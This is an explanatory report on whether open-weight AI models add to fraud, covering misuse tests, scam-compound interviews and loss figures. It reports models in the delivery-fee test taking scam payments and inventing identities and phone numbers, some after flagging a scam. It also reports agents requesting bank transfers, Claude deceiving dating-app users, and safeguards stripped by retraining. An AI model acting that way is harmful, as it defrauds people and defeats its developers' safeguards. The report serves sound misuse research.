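# Do open-weight AI models substantially increase fraud and impersonation scams?

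## What open-weight models are and how their added risk is judged

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented machines. Meta's Llama language models and the image generator Stable Diffusion are well-known examples. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (API), and the developer can monitor what they do and ban their accounts. Criminals can get useful material from either kind, so the dispute is over whether publishing the weights makes fraud noticeably worse than it would otherwise be.

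Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, so a caller can pose as a relative in trouble or a manager ordering a payment. Face-swap software replaces one face with another in an image or video, sometimes live during a call. Both can produce deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Language models can write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. They can also keep up the chat in romance-baiting, where a scammer builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Scammers ran versions of all these schemes before generative AI, using stolen photographs, hired typists and persuasive phone calls, which makes the added risk hard to measure.

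### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how open models differ from closed ones. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt for their own purposes.) Open models reach more people, and users can customise them more freely and run them locally. Their developers cannot withdraw them or easily see how people use them.

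Running a model locally matters most to fraudsters who want to stay unseen. Every request to a closed service passes through the company's machines, but when a model runs on a home computer, nobody else sees the request or the result. Renting a cloud machine changes little, because the model's developer still sees nothing by default. Developers could arrange some monitoring with firms that specialise in hosting open models, since those firms know which models they serve, but scammers can go elsewhere.

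Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can undo this with further training. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cited researchers who did this to one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Watermarks, hidden signals that let software identify generated media as synthetic, are also easier to remove, and users of Stable Diffusion have switched them off.

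A developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are out. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA weights to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost immediately, and Meta had no way to recall the copies.

Closed models can also be misused. Users trick them into answering forbidden requests, which is called jailbreaking, and some developers let customers retrain closed models through the API. The company can respond by screening requests or closing accounts, but NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, and its safeguards have to be tested to see how well they work.

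### GPT-2, the first dispute

The argument over release and misuse took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited fraud and other possible malicious uses among the reasons for withholding it, listing misleading news articles, impersonation of others online, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing.

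OpenAI used what it called staged release. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), in February, followed by a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it wanted to give researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to grow warier of what it read.

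When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual instances. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public. OpenAI added that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could build such a model without its help. Several researchers did reproduce GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

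Opinions differed at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's caution on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

I would not read much into the quiet nine months, and neither did OpenAI.

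GPT-2 was a poor tool for fraud. Even on familiar subjects, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable. Anyone misusing it at home would also have been hard to detect. Withholding a tool prevents little if the people who want it can get something just as good elsewhere. The successful copies of GPT-2 raised this problem, which is still central to the debate.

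### Counting only what open release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that open release adds compared with a stated alternative, such as closed models or older tools. Its size depends on substitution, which is when a scammer switches to another tool because the preferred one is unavailable.

Marginal risk depends heavily on how many scammers could do as well without open-weight tools, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators find 100 scams run with these tools, each of which took $1,000 from its victim. If the tools disappeared and 90 of the scammers could take just as much using a closed service, older software or hired help, only the other 10 scams would count towards marginal risk, a loss of $10,000. If only 30 could switch, 70 scams would count, a loss of $70,000. The investigators' files would be the same in both cases, because they record which tool each scammer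 used but not what he would have done without it.

Some scammers might switch and earn less. Say that 20 of the 90 took only $500 each afterwards, because the substitute voice was less convincing or because a company kept closing their accounts. Those 20 scams now count in part, which adds $10,000 and doubles the first estimate to $20,000. In general:

marginal loss = the sum, over all scams, of (loss with the open tool − loss with the scammer's best substitute)

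The second term is zero for a scam that would not happen without open-weight models. Whether the total is substantial depends on the number of scams as well as the share that could switch, since 70 extra scams would be a very small increase in a country that already has a million.

### Six steps, applied to phishing and cloned voices

Kapoor and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a six-step framework, adapted from threat models used in computer security. They then graded one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse on whether it addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. The spear phishing study was Hazell's 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and the voice cloning study was a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone.

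The analyst first identifies the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. Both papers did this clearly. Hazell described low-skilled criminals who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model. Ovadya and Whittlestone described attackers, with or without machine learning expertise, who use cloned voices in financial scams.

The next step is to establish the existing risk, which is the harm that would occur without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful phishing but did not describe the overall damage from spear phishing. The voice-cloning paper mentioned financial crime but included little about the harm voice scams were causing at the time. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether open models increase the harm.

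The third step is to examine existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues marked this step absent from Hazell's analysis because he barely analysed how well those filters work. Comparable defences against a cloned voice include calling back on a known number or having a bank check an unusual payment. Ovadya and Whittlestone discussed precautions at two synthetic-media companies, Synthesia and Lyrebird, but did little to analyse whether they worked.

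The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found none in the phishing paper and some in the voice-cloning paper. The voice-cloning paper discussed how openness makes a tool easier to reproduce and modify, but it hardly compared open tools with closed ones.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. In the phishing paper, Hazell proposed AI-based defences without establishing whether existing ones would fail. In the voice-cloning paper, Ovadya and Whittlestone considered delaying a release or withholding parts of it, but not how much protection that would give. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Ovadya and Whittlestone did so clearly. Hazell did not examine the phishing paper's assumptions, including the assumption that existing defences would fail, even though scam emails are cheap to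 write without AI.

Six of the seven studies were graded incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of child sexual abuse material. The grades measure the evidence in each paper, so a risk may be high even where the grade is low. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study may be sound and still fail to show, on its own, that open models increase the risk. Their group of 25 authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and academics at Princeton and Stanford.

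Showing that an open model can write a hundred persuasive, personalised phishing emails is not enough to show that it adds risk. Filters may stop the emails, a closed model may write them equally well, and a person could have written them for a modest wage. Closed services have particular trouble refusing such requests because the text of a good phishing email is often innocuous. The harm lies in the link or attachment, which the model may never receive, and a model that refused every personal and persuasive message would be useless to honest marketers. However, a company that runs a closed service can also monitor an account's volume and pattern of use over weeks, and may catch a campaign that no individual email would reveal. How often companies do so is an empirical question, as is how well open tools compare with closed ones in direct tests.

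Kapoor and colleagues reached a much firmer conclusion about sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, judging the marginal risk of open models considerable and the plausible defences hard. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the adapted model, a novice can do what used to take skill with Photoshop. Closed services can block such requests, but users of open models easily get round the restrictions, and the paper cites real incidents with identifiable victims. Because the image itself is the harm, a company can recognise and refuse it in a way it cannot with a polite email about an invoice. The finding is relevant to fraud when blackmailers use such images for sextortion, but it does not apply to phishing. Voice cloning falls between the two, because the words may be harmless but a company can at least demand proof that the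 speaker agreed to the copy.

### The US government's review

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists. NTIA counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from closed models and the risk from smaller models and other technology. For policies that would restrict release, the risk also had to be greater than that from weights already in circulation.

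NTIA's review covered fraud only briefly. Its discussion of cyberattacks included voice cloning and automated phishing as forms of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access. NTIA thought the help that open weights give to social engineering and phishing might be the most significant near-term cyber risk. It also noted that attackers may see no reason to spend time and money replacing methods that already work, and it called the overall marginal risk in this area uncertain.

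NTIA reasoned that current open models might not make political impersonation substantially worse, since closed models could already produce deepfakes. Its main example was a January 2024 robocall, made with a proprietary voice-cloning model, that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. For sexual imagery, however, NTIA found that open models increased the risk compared with both closed models and older technology.

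The review's scope limits what we can conclude from it about scams. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA acknowledged that many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion. People can make deepfake videos on a personal computer. The review therefore largely excluded small models for faking faces and voices. Under NTIA's test, the existence of these small models also counted against finding a marginal risk in larger ones.

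The public comments were divided. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. Access Now, a digital-rights group, warned that malicious users could remove safety features and produce deceptive material at scale. The software platform GitHub wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions, and the data company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed that risk. None of these arguments was specifically about fraud. NTIA observed that OpenAI's example also supports the opposing view, because it shows capable attackers choosing closed models when open ones were available.

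NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government gather evidence, compare it against set thresholds and act if a risk crossed them. It also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Federal policy has since moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the development of open-weight models.

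## Tests of language models and voice-cloning products

### A delivery-fee scam with ten models

In one common scam on buy-and-sell sites, the seller offers furniture for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never turns up. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested whether language models would play this seller. Squire gave ten current models the role in plain instructions that never mentioned a scam, and made no attempt to defeat their safeguards. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, for a total of 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), typically by the third turn.

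All four buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, but they differed in how much reassurance they needed. Three paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the model went along with the scam. One of these three disliked paying ahead but usually accepted an offer to split the fee. The fourth, whom Squire called guarded, would not pay a stranger without a phone number, a full name or some other sign that the person could be found, and paid in only 21%. To check the automated scoring, a human coder labelled 100 conversations without seeing the original labels and agreed with them on the outcome in 92.

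Squire tested both open and closed models but did not total the results for each group. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026), and Meta released those of Muse Spark Open on 15 October (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen come from developers that regularly publish weights, and Squire reached all four through independent hosting firms. If these six count as open, totals calculated from Squire's results table show payment in 544 of 720 conversations with open models (76%) and 193 of 480 with closed ones (40%).

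| Model | Weights | Buyer paid (of 120) | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 104 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 102 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 99 | 19 | 4 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | open | 92 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 | open | 89 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | open | 58 | 0 | 1 | 55 |
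| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | closed | 90 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 78 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 25 | 0 | 88 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The closed models varied widely. Grok refused every time, while GPT took payment in 90 of 120 conversations, more than either Qwen or Muse. Excluding Grok raises the closed models' average from 40% to 54%.

Marginal risk should be measured against the most cooperative closed model, not by comparing averages, because a scammer who lost access to open models would switch to that one. The three easier buyers paid GPT in all 90 of their conversations with it, and paid DeepSeek, the most successful open model, in 89. DeepSeek's overall lead comes entirely from the guarded buyer, who paid it 15 times and never paid GPT.

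All 50 of the guarded buyer's payments went to open models. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM received most of them by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. But Squire confined both sides to the chat, so the buyer could not call the number to check it. A real buyer could, so I suspect the open models' advantage would be smaller.

The difference in cost between the two groups matters little in this scam, because both cost far less per payment than the fee of $35 or $70. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The seller's side alone cost under half a cent per payment with DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen or GLM, and about 13 cents with Opus.

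The closed models' safeguards also worked less consistently than their refusals suggest. Squire read the sellers' private reasoning where it was available and found 472 conversations in which the model had identified a possible scam. The seller took the money anyway in 133 of these, 90 of which involved the two Claude models. In one, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". However, while Opus rarely refused outright, it agreed in 88 conversations that the buyer did not have to pay until the furniture arrived, which protected the buyer just as well.

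Muse was an exception among the open models. It stopped and warned the buyer in 55 of 120 conversations. But Squire tested the models as supplied, and anyone who downloads Muse can try to train this behavior out of it.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often real people would pay. The buyers were language models whose instructions mentioned a simulation. Each model played both buyer and scammer, so if GPT plays a trusting buyer, it also looks like a better scammer. Squire tested one scam in one language, and left out the marketplace account and the means of moving the money. The test ran only on hosted services, so it did not measure the privacy of running a model at home. All 1,200 conversations finished, but a few hundred chats by one researcher may not trigger the monitoring that a working scam operation might.

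### A romance scam from dating site to bank transfer

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions through software, could run a romance scam more cheaply than the staff of a scam centre. The agents worked in a synthetic environment that linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. A run counted as complete if the agent emailed its target a request for a bank transfer with payment details.

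*Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study that tested 19 models ten times each. The agents reached the transfer request in 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all with open models, so at least three models must have reached that stage. The 11% understates what the best models can do, because it also includes closed models, which generally stopped earlier, and very small models that lacked the ability to finish.

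Completed runs with open models cost about $0.20 each on average. This covers use of the model but not the scammer's other expenses. The researchers also reported an average of about $0.30 per run, and estimated that capable open models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

That saving does not lead directly to more fraud. If scammers can't use closed models, their best substitute is human workers, who are available in large numbers. Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams. A victim who would have lost $10,000 to one of those workers loses no more to an agent that costs 20 cents. Marginal risk rises if cheaper agents let scammers approach more people, or attract scammers who could never have hired staff.

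Francis and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests how this could happen. Sending crude, obvious messages in bulk is an efficient way for scammers to find susceptible people. Most others ignore the messages, which saves scammers hours of talking to people who would never pay. If an hour of talking costs a few cents, scammers can also afford to pursue people who are less likely to pay.

The experiment could not test whether those people would pay, because the researchers had programmed the synthetic profiles to comply. Real targets may ask for a video call or report the account, and a romance scam can take weeks. The researchers suggested that future experiments include longer conversations, less compliant targets, account bans and mixed teams of people and AI. The week-long chat experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from real people about trust.

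### Why the results for closed models differ

No closed model wrote a request for a transfer in the romance test, but three of the four closed models in Squire's marketplace test took money. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. An honest seller who charges for delivery could have written nearly everything the marketplace seller wrote, and the fraud happens outside the chat, when the furniture never arrives. A romance scam involves a false identity, feigned affection and eventually a request for money, so the chat contains more signs of fraud and more points at which a model might stop. A romance scam also takes more skill. Squire concluded that the models were limited by willingness rather than capability, but that test used a chat of only a few turns. Very small models failed the romance task because they were not capable of it.

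The instructions probably affected the results too. Squire's instructions described an ordinary seller with a delivery charge. Francis and colleagues used the same set-up for every model, without trying to bypass safeguards or tuning for individual models. Different wording might have produced different refusals in both studies.

The two studies also defined success differently. Squire counted an attempt as successful only if the simulated buyer paid, so the result depended on how suspicious the buyer model was. Francis and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the agent merely asked for the money.

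I find the romance result the stronger evidence that open models add something, because it covers a complete scam in which the closed models tested could not replace them, at least without more effort. For a quick scam that looks like ordinary commerce, a scammer could have switched to GPT and lost little.

### What removing the safeguards adds

In an earlier study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models acted as advisers to a human criminal planning a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft. Two of the 14 were open models that other people had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests.

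The researchers worked with law enforcement to develop two six-point scales. One measured whether a response gave the criminal something usable, and the other whether it gathered information better than a web search. Across more than 20,000 evaluations, 88.5% of responses were rated as refusals or generic material on the first scale. Another 5.6% were rated ready for immediate use or better. That share was 22.5% for the two retrained models.

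The gap was much smaller for information. The retrained models gave detailed guidance (the fourth level or higher) in 10.7% of responses, compared with 7.5% for all models together. Mistral Medium, which was not one of the retrained models, had the highest predicted information score when requests sounded innocent. So removing the safeguards seems to have mattered more for getting finished scam material than for learning how scams work.

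Larger and newer models did not consistently give more help, and the institute concluded that safety training mattered more than capability. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, its summary of the study, also notes that retrained models of this kind are widely available. Scammers therefore don't need to do the retraining themselves.

Mai and colleagues still judged the overall help to be limited. Their comparison with web search relied on expert judgement, since nobody did the same tasks with a search engine. The two retrained models were also small (8 billion and 24 billion parameters). A retrained version of a stronger model such as Kimi K3 might be considerably more useful to a criminal, so I would not treat these figures as an upper limit for open models in late 2026.

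### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

Spear phishing is easier to test on people, because researchers can send volunteers harmless emails and see who falls for them. Mai and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen used 240 interactions to test whether six language models would write phishing emails. The resulting emails deceived 11% of their older volunteers.

That rate is high enough to worry about, since sending another email costs almost nothing. But because it covers all six models together, it doesn't show whether the open models did better than the closed ones, or whether any of them did better than a human writer.

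Julian Hazell's 2023 phishing study, which Kapoor and colleagues graded, used only closed models. He used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate messages for more than 600 Members of Parliament, according to Mai and colleagues. A scammer without open models could evidently have got personalised messages from a closed one, at least until the provider noticed. To measure what open models add, researchers would have to send comparable groups of volunteers emails written by an open model, a closed model or a person, then record how many volunteers each deceived and how often the closed service refused or banned the account.

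### Cloned voices

Language models can carry out both written and phone scams. Squire cites work by Fang and colleagues, who built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Impersonating a particular person also requires cloning their voice, and companies sell tools that do this.

In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. The testers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with those four, as Axios reported in *AI voice-cloning scams*. These four products had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent or of limiting customers to cloning their own voices. Four of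 the six services let people create a custom voice for free.

In early 2025, a scammer who could not run an open voice model had several commercial ones to choose from, so it is hard to argue that open models were essential for voice scams then. Open models did offer more privacy, although a free account with a company may reveal little about its owner.

Consumer Reports urged voice-cloning companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent, such as requiring a recorded statement from the speaker. Such checks would make commercial products less useful to scammers as substitutes for open voice models, so the marginal risk of the open models would rise even if the models themselves stayed the same.

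Rahul Sood, chief product officer at the security company Pindrop, told Axios that the human ear could no longer tell a cloned voice from a real one. Pindrop sells fraud-detection tools, so it has an interest in that claim, and Sood did not say whether it held equally for open and commercial tools. Consumer Reports assessed only commercial products, so its findings do not show whether open tools produce equally convincing voices. In a direct comparison for fraud, people would hear open and commercial clones of someone they know, over the phone and without warning.

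The lack of warning matters because victims rarely listen as carefully as people in a laboratory. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a tearful call from someone he took to be his son, who said he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn said he went into "action mode", and he was close to wiring money when his real son called. A clone good enough to fool a frightened parent for a minute may be much worse than the best commercial product.

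## Tools found in real scams and what the loss figures show

### What workers in scam compounds use

Much of the world's romance-baiting comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to chat with victims. Between 2022 and 2025, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, polish drafts and write replies based on the chat so far.

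Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but a copy running on the compound's own computers sends nothing to its developer, so the managers were probably thinking of the Chinese companies' apps and online services. If so, the privacy of running a model locally played little part in their choice.

Cost was the main barrier to having AI run whole conversations, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API use. That may have changed, since Francis and colleagues estimated in 2026 that capable open models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did work that AI might take over, making first contact with victims or building their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, a stage insiders thought too important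 to leave to a machine.

C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) supports the interviews with evidence from source code. The non-profit research group, working with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined the code of two sets of tools they used. It found that companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam operations.

This suggests that closed language models were good enough for the scam compounds and easy enough to get. However, Gressel and colleagues found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the group is not a random sample of scammers. The interviews also ended in 2025, before the release of stronger open models such as Kimi K3.

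### A week of chatting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that used two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of the conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

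The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener". A few had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person.

The human partners were a weak comparison, though. They were university staff with six hours of training, whereas compound workers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. The researchers asked the volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the test is weak evidence of whether a stranger would have kept replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

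The AI succeeded using closed models, which is the important point for judging marginal risk. The best open models of late 2026 could probably do as well as these older closed ones.

Content filters gave scammers little reason to leave closed services. Gressel and colleagues ran three filters from AI companies on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats, and none correctly identified any of the scams. The filters flagged a few chats, but only because of innocent remarks. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which involve threats and urgent demands. Romance-baiting looks like friendly conversation until someone mentions money, and by then a senior scammer may have taken over.

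### Face swaps on video calls

Open software has a clearer role when a victim asks to see the person they have been chatting with. Gressel and colleagues classed short face-swapped video calls as routine in the compounds, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 interviewees reported them.

In May 2026 the news site 404 Media published *‘HELLO BOSS’*, an investigation of Haotian AI, a live face-swap program marketed to scammers. A reporter obtained a copy, ran it on a gaming laptop, and watched his own face appear on someone else's body during a Microsoft Teams call. 404 Media found that Haotian is "likely based on open source face swap tools", according to an extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. The investigation also linked Haotian to money launderers and to businesses that supply scam compounds, and found that it had earned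 its makers more than $4 million.

Strictly, open source means that the code is public. Face-swap projects usually also publish their trained weights, because the code is of little use without them, so Haotian probably depends on open-weight models.

It is harder to say how much those models add. 404 Media concluded that Haotian's real value was its technical support, which suggests that many customers could not have managed with the free tools alone. If so, open weights helped mainly by giving one skilled supplier something to package and sell. Without them, Haotian's makers would have had to train or license a model. A business with $4 million in revenue might have done that, but probably later and at a higher price.

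Compounds can also put real people on camera. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* (2026), citing Wired, describes advertisements recruiting people as "AI models" to make around a hundred live video calls a day. A compound without face swaps could build a false identity around a hired person's real face, but it would need a suitable person for every identity.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has warned that the growing availability of open-source tools increases the risk, according to PCrisk's *Cybercrime Cartels In South East Asia Leveraging AI*. The UN office also recorded a steep rise in mentions of deepfake tools on Telegram channels used as criminal marketplaces. These mentions don't show that the tools were sold or used in successful scams, but the rise fits with what the insiders described. Of all the tools found in real scams, live face-swap software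 gives the best reason to think that open models have made a difference.

### What closed providers can see

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the criminals they catch using their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam aimed at young Indonesian men that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who responded, and scammers then used both automated and human chat to push them into paying for a series of "missions". Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a key reason the scam attracted people.

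Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger operation, in which a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Users bought in-app coins to keep chatting. The studio paid real people to handle video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. It also used models from other companies to edit images and suggest replies. Anthropic did not name these models, so it is unclear whether any were open-weight.

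Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved, but the dating-app studio had already reached thousands of people before Anthropic stopped it. Claude had stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

These reports cannot show how common closed models are among scammers, because each company sees only its own users and none sees the open models scammers run locally. OpenAI's list of cases could look the same whether local models were used in a tenth of AI-assisted scams or nine-tenths. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic said it had picked the most notable and novel ones.

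AI providers learn about local models only when their users happen to reveal them. OpenAI found out that a Chinese influence operation was running local models because someone involved asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Users in another case, probably also in China, asked ChatGPT about FaceFusion, a downloadable face-swap program. Anthropic caught a consultant using Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. None of these cases was a fraud, but a scam group could also use a closed model to write its software and an open one to talk to victims.

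The interviews are better evidence on this point, since a worker can describe any tool he has used, whoever made it. They suggest that compounds did use ChatGPT heavily, and that this pattern did not just reflect what OpenAI could see. They are much weaker evidence about small groups and lone scammers working elsewhere.

### The Biden robocall and the Arup video call

Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that a political consultant had paid him to make the recording for the January 2024 Biden robocall. He said he used ElevenLabs, a commercial tool, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The call led the US communications regulator to rule that existing robocall law covers AI voices. It was not a scam for money, but it shows how easily someone could clone a famous voice at the time without an open model.

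The best-known corporate deepfake fraud took place the same month. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the scammers. Hong Kong police said the other participants were fakes made from public footage and recorded in advance, but did not publicly identify the software. Because the videos were prerecorded, the scammers did not need a live face swap and could have spent days improving the result with almost any tool. The case is good evidence that deepfakes can be used to steal a great deal of money, but not that the scammers needed open models.

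### Sextortion with generated images

In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Victims often sent the first pictures themselves, believing they were talking to someone their own age. With an image generator, a blackmailer can skip that step and make a fake from an ordinary photograph.

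It is unclear how many extortion scams use AI-generated sexual images. The FBI counted 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all extortion complaints, but the extortion category also covers other threats. The published figures also aren't broken down by the program used. Open models are a plausible source of the images, since Kapoor and colleagues found that such models considerably increase the risk of sexual imagery made without consent.

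Financial losses also understate the harm. People under 20 made 11,316 of the sextortion complaints but reported losing only $1.3 million, or about $115 each. Many may have had no money to send, and the threat can be devastating even if the victim never pays.

### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

Some sellers offer scammers chatbots that they claim will answer anything. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. The seller closed it within weeks, but others kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other sent its requests to xAI's Grok through the company's API.

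The name of a criminal chatbot is therefore a poor guide to the model it runs on. Europol, the EU's police agency, has described dark-web language models that people built or adapted to work without the restrictions of commercial ones, according to Piracy Monitor's *Europol*.

The version that ran on Grok shows that a seller could use a closed model for this purpose in 2025. Doing so may be harder now, because a newer Grok refused every time in Squire's marketplace test. If other closed models become as strict, sellers will have more reason to use open ones.

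### What the loss figures count

None of the main loss figures separates open tools from closed ones. They give only a rough idea of how much fraud involves AI at all.

The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints with a reference to AI in 2025. The people who filed them reported losing $893 million, which is 4.3% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The share varied by type of crime:

| Type of complaint | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
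|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

The 4.3% could be too high or too low. Any complaint that mentions AI qualifies, so the count might include complaints about fake investments in AI companies whose promoters used no AI. But many victims never realise that a scammer used AI, as the FBI points out. The FBI did not publish a comparable count for earlier years, so these figures cannot show growth.

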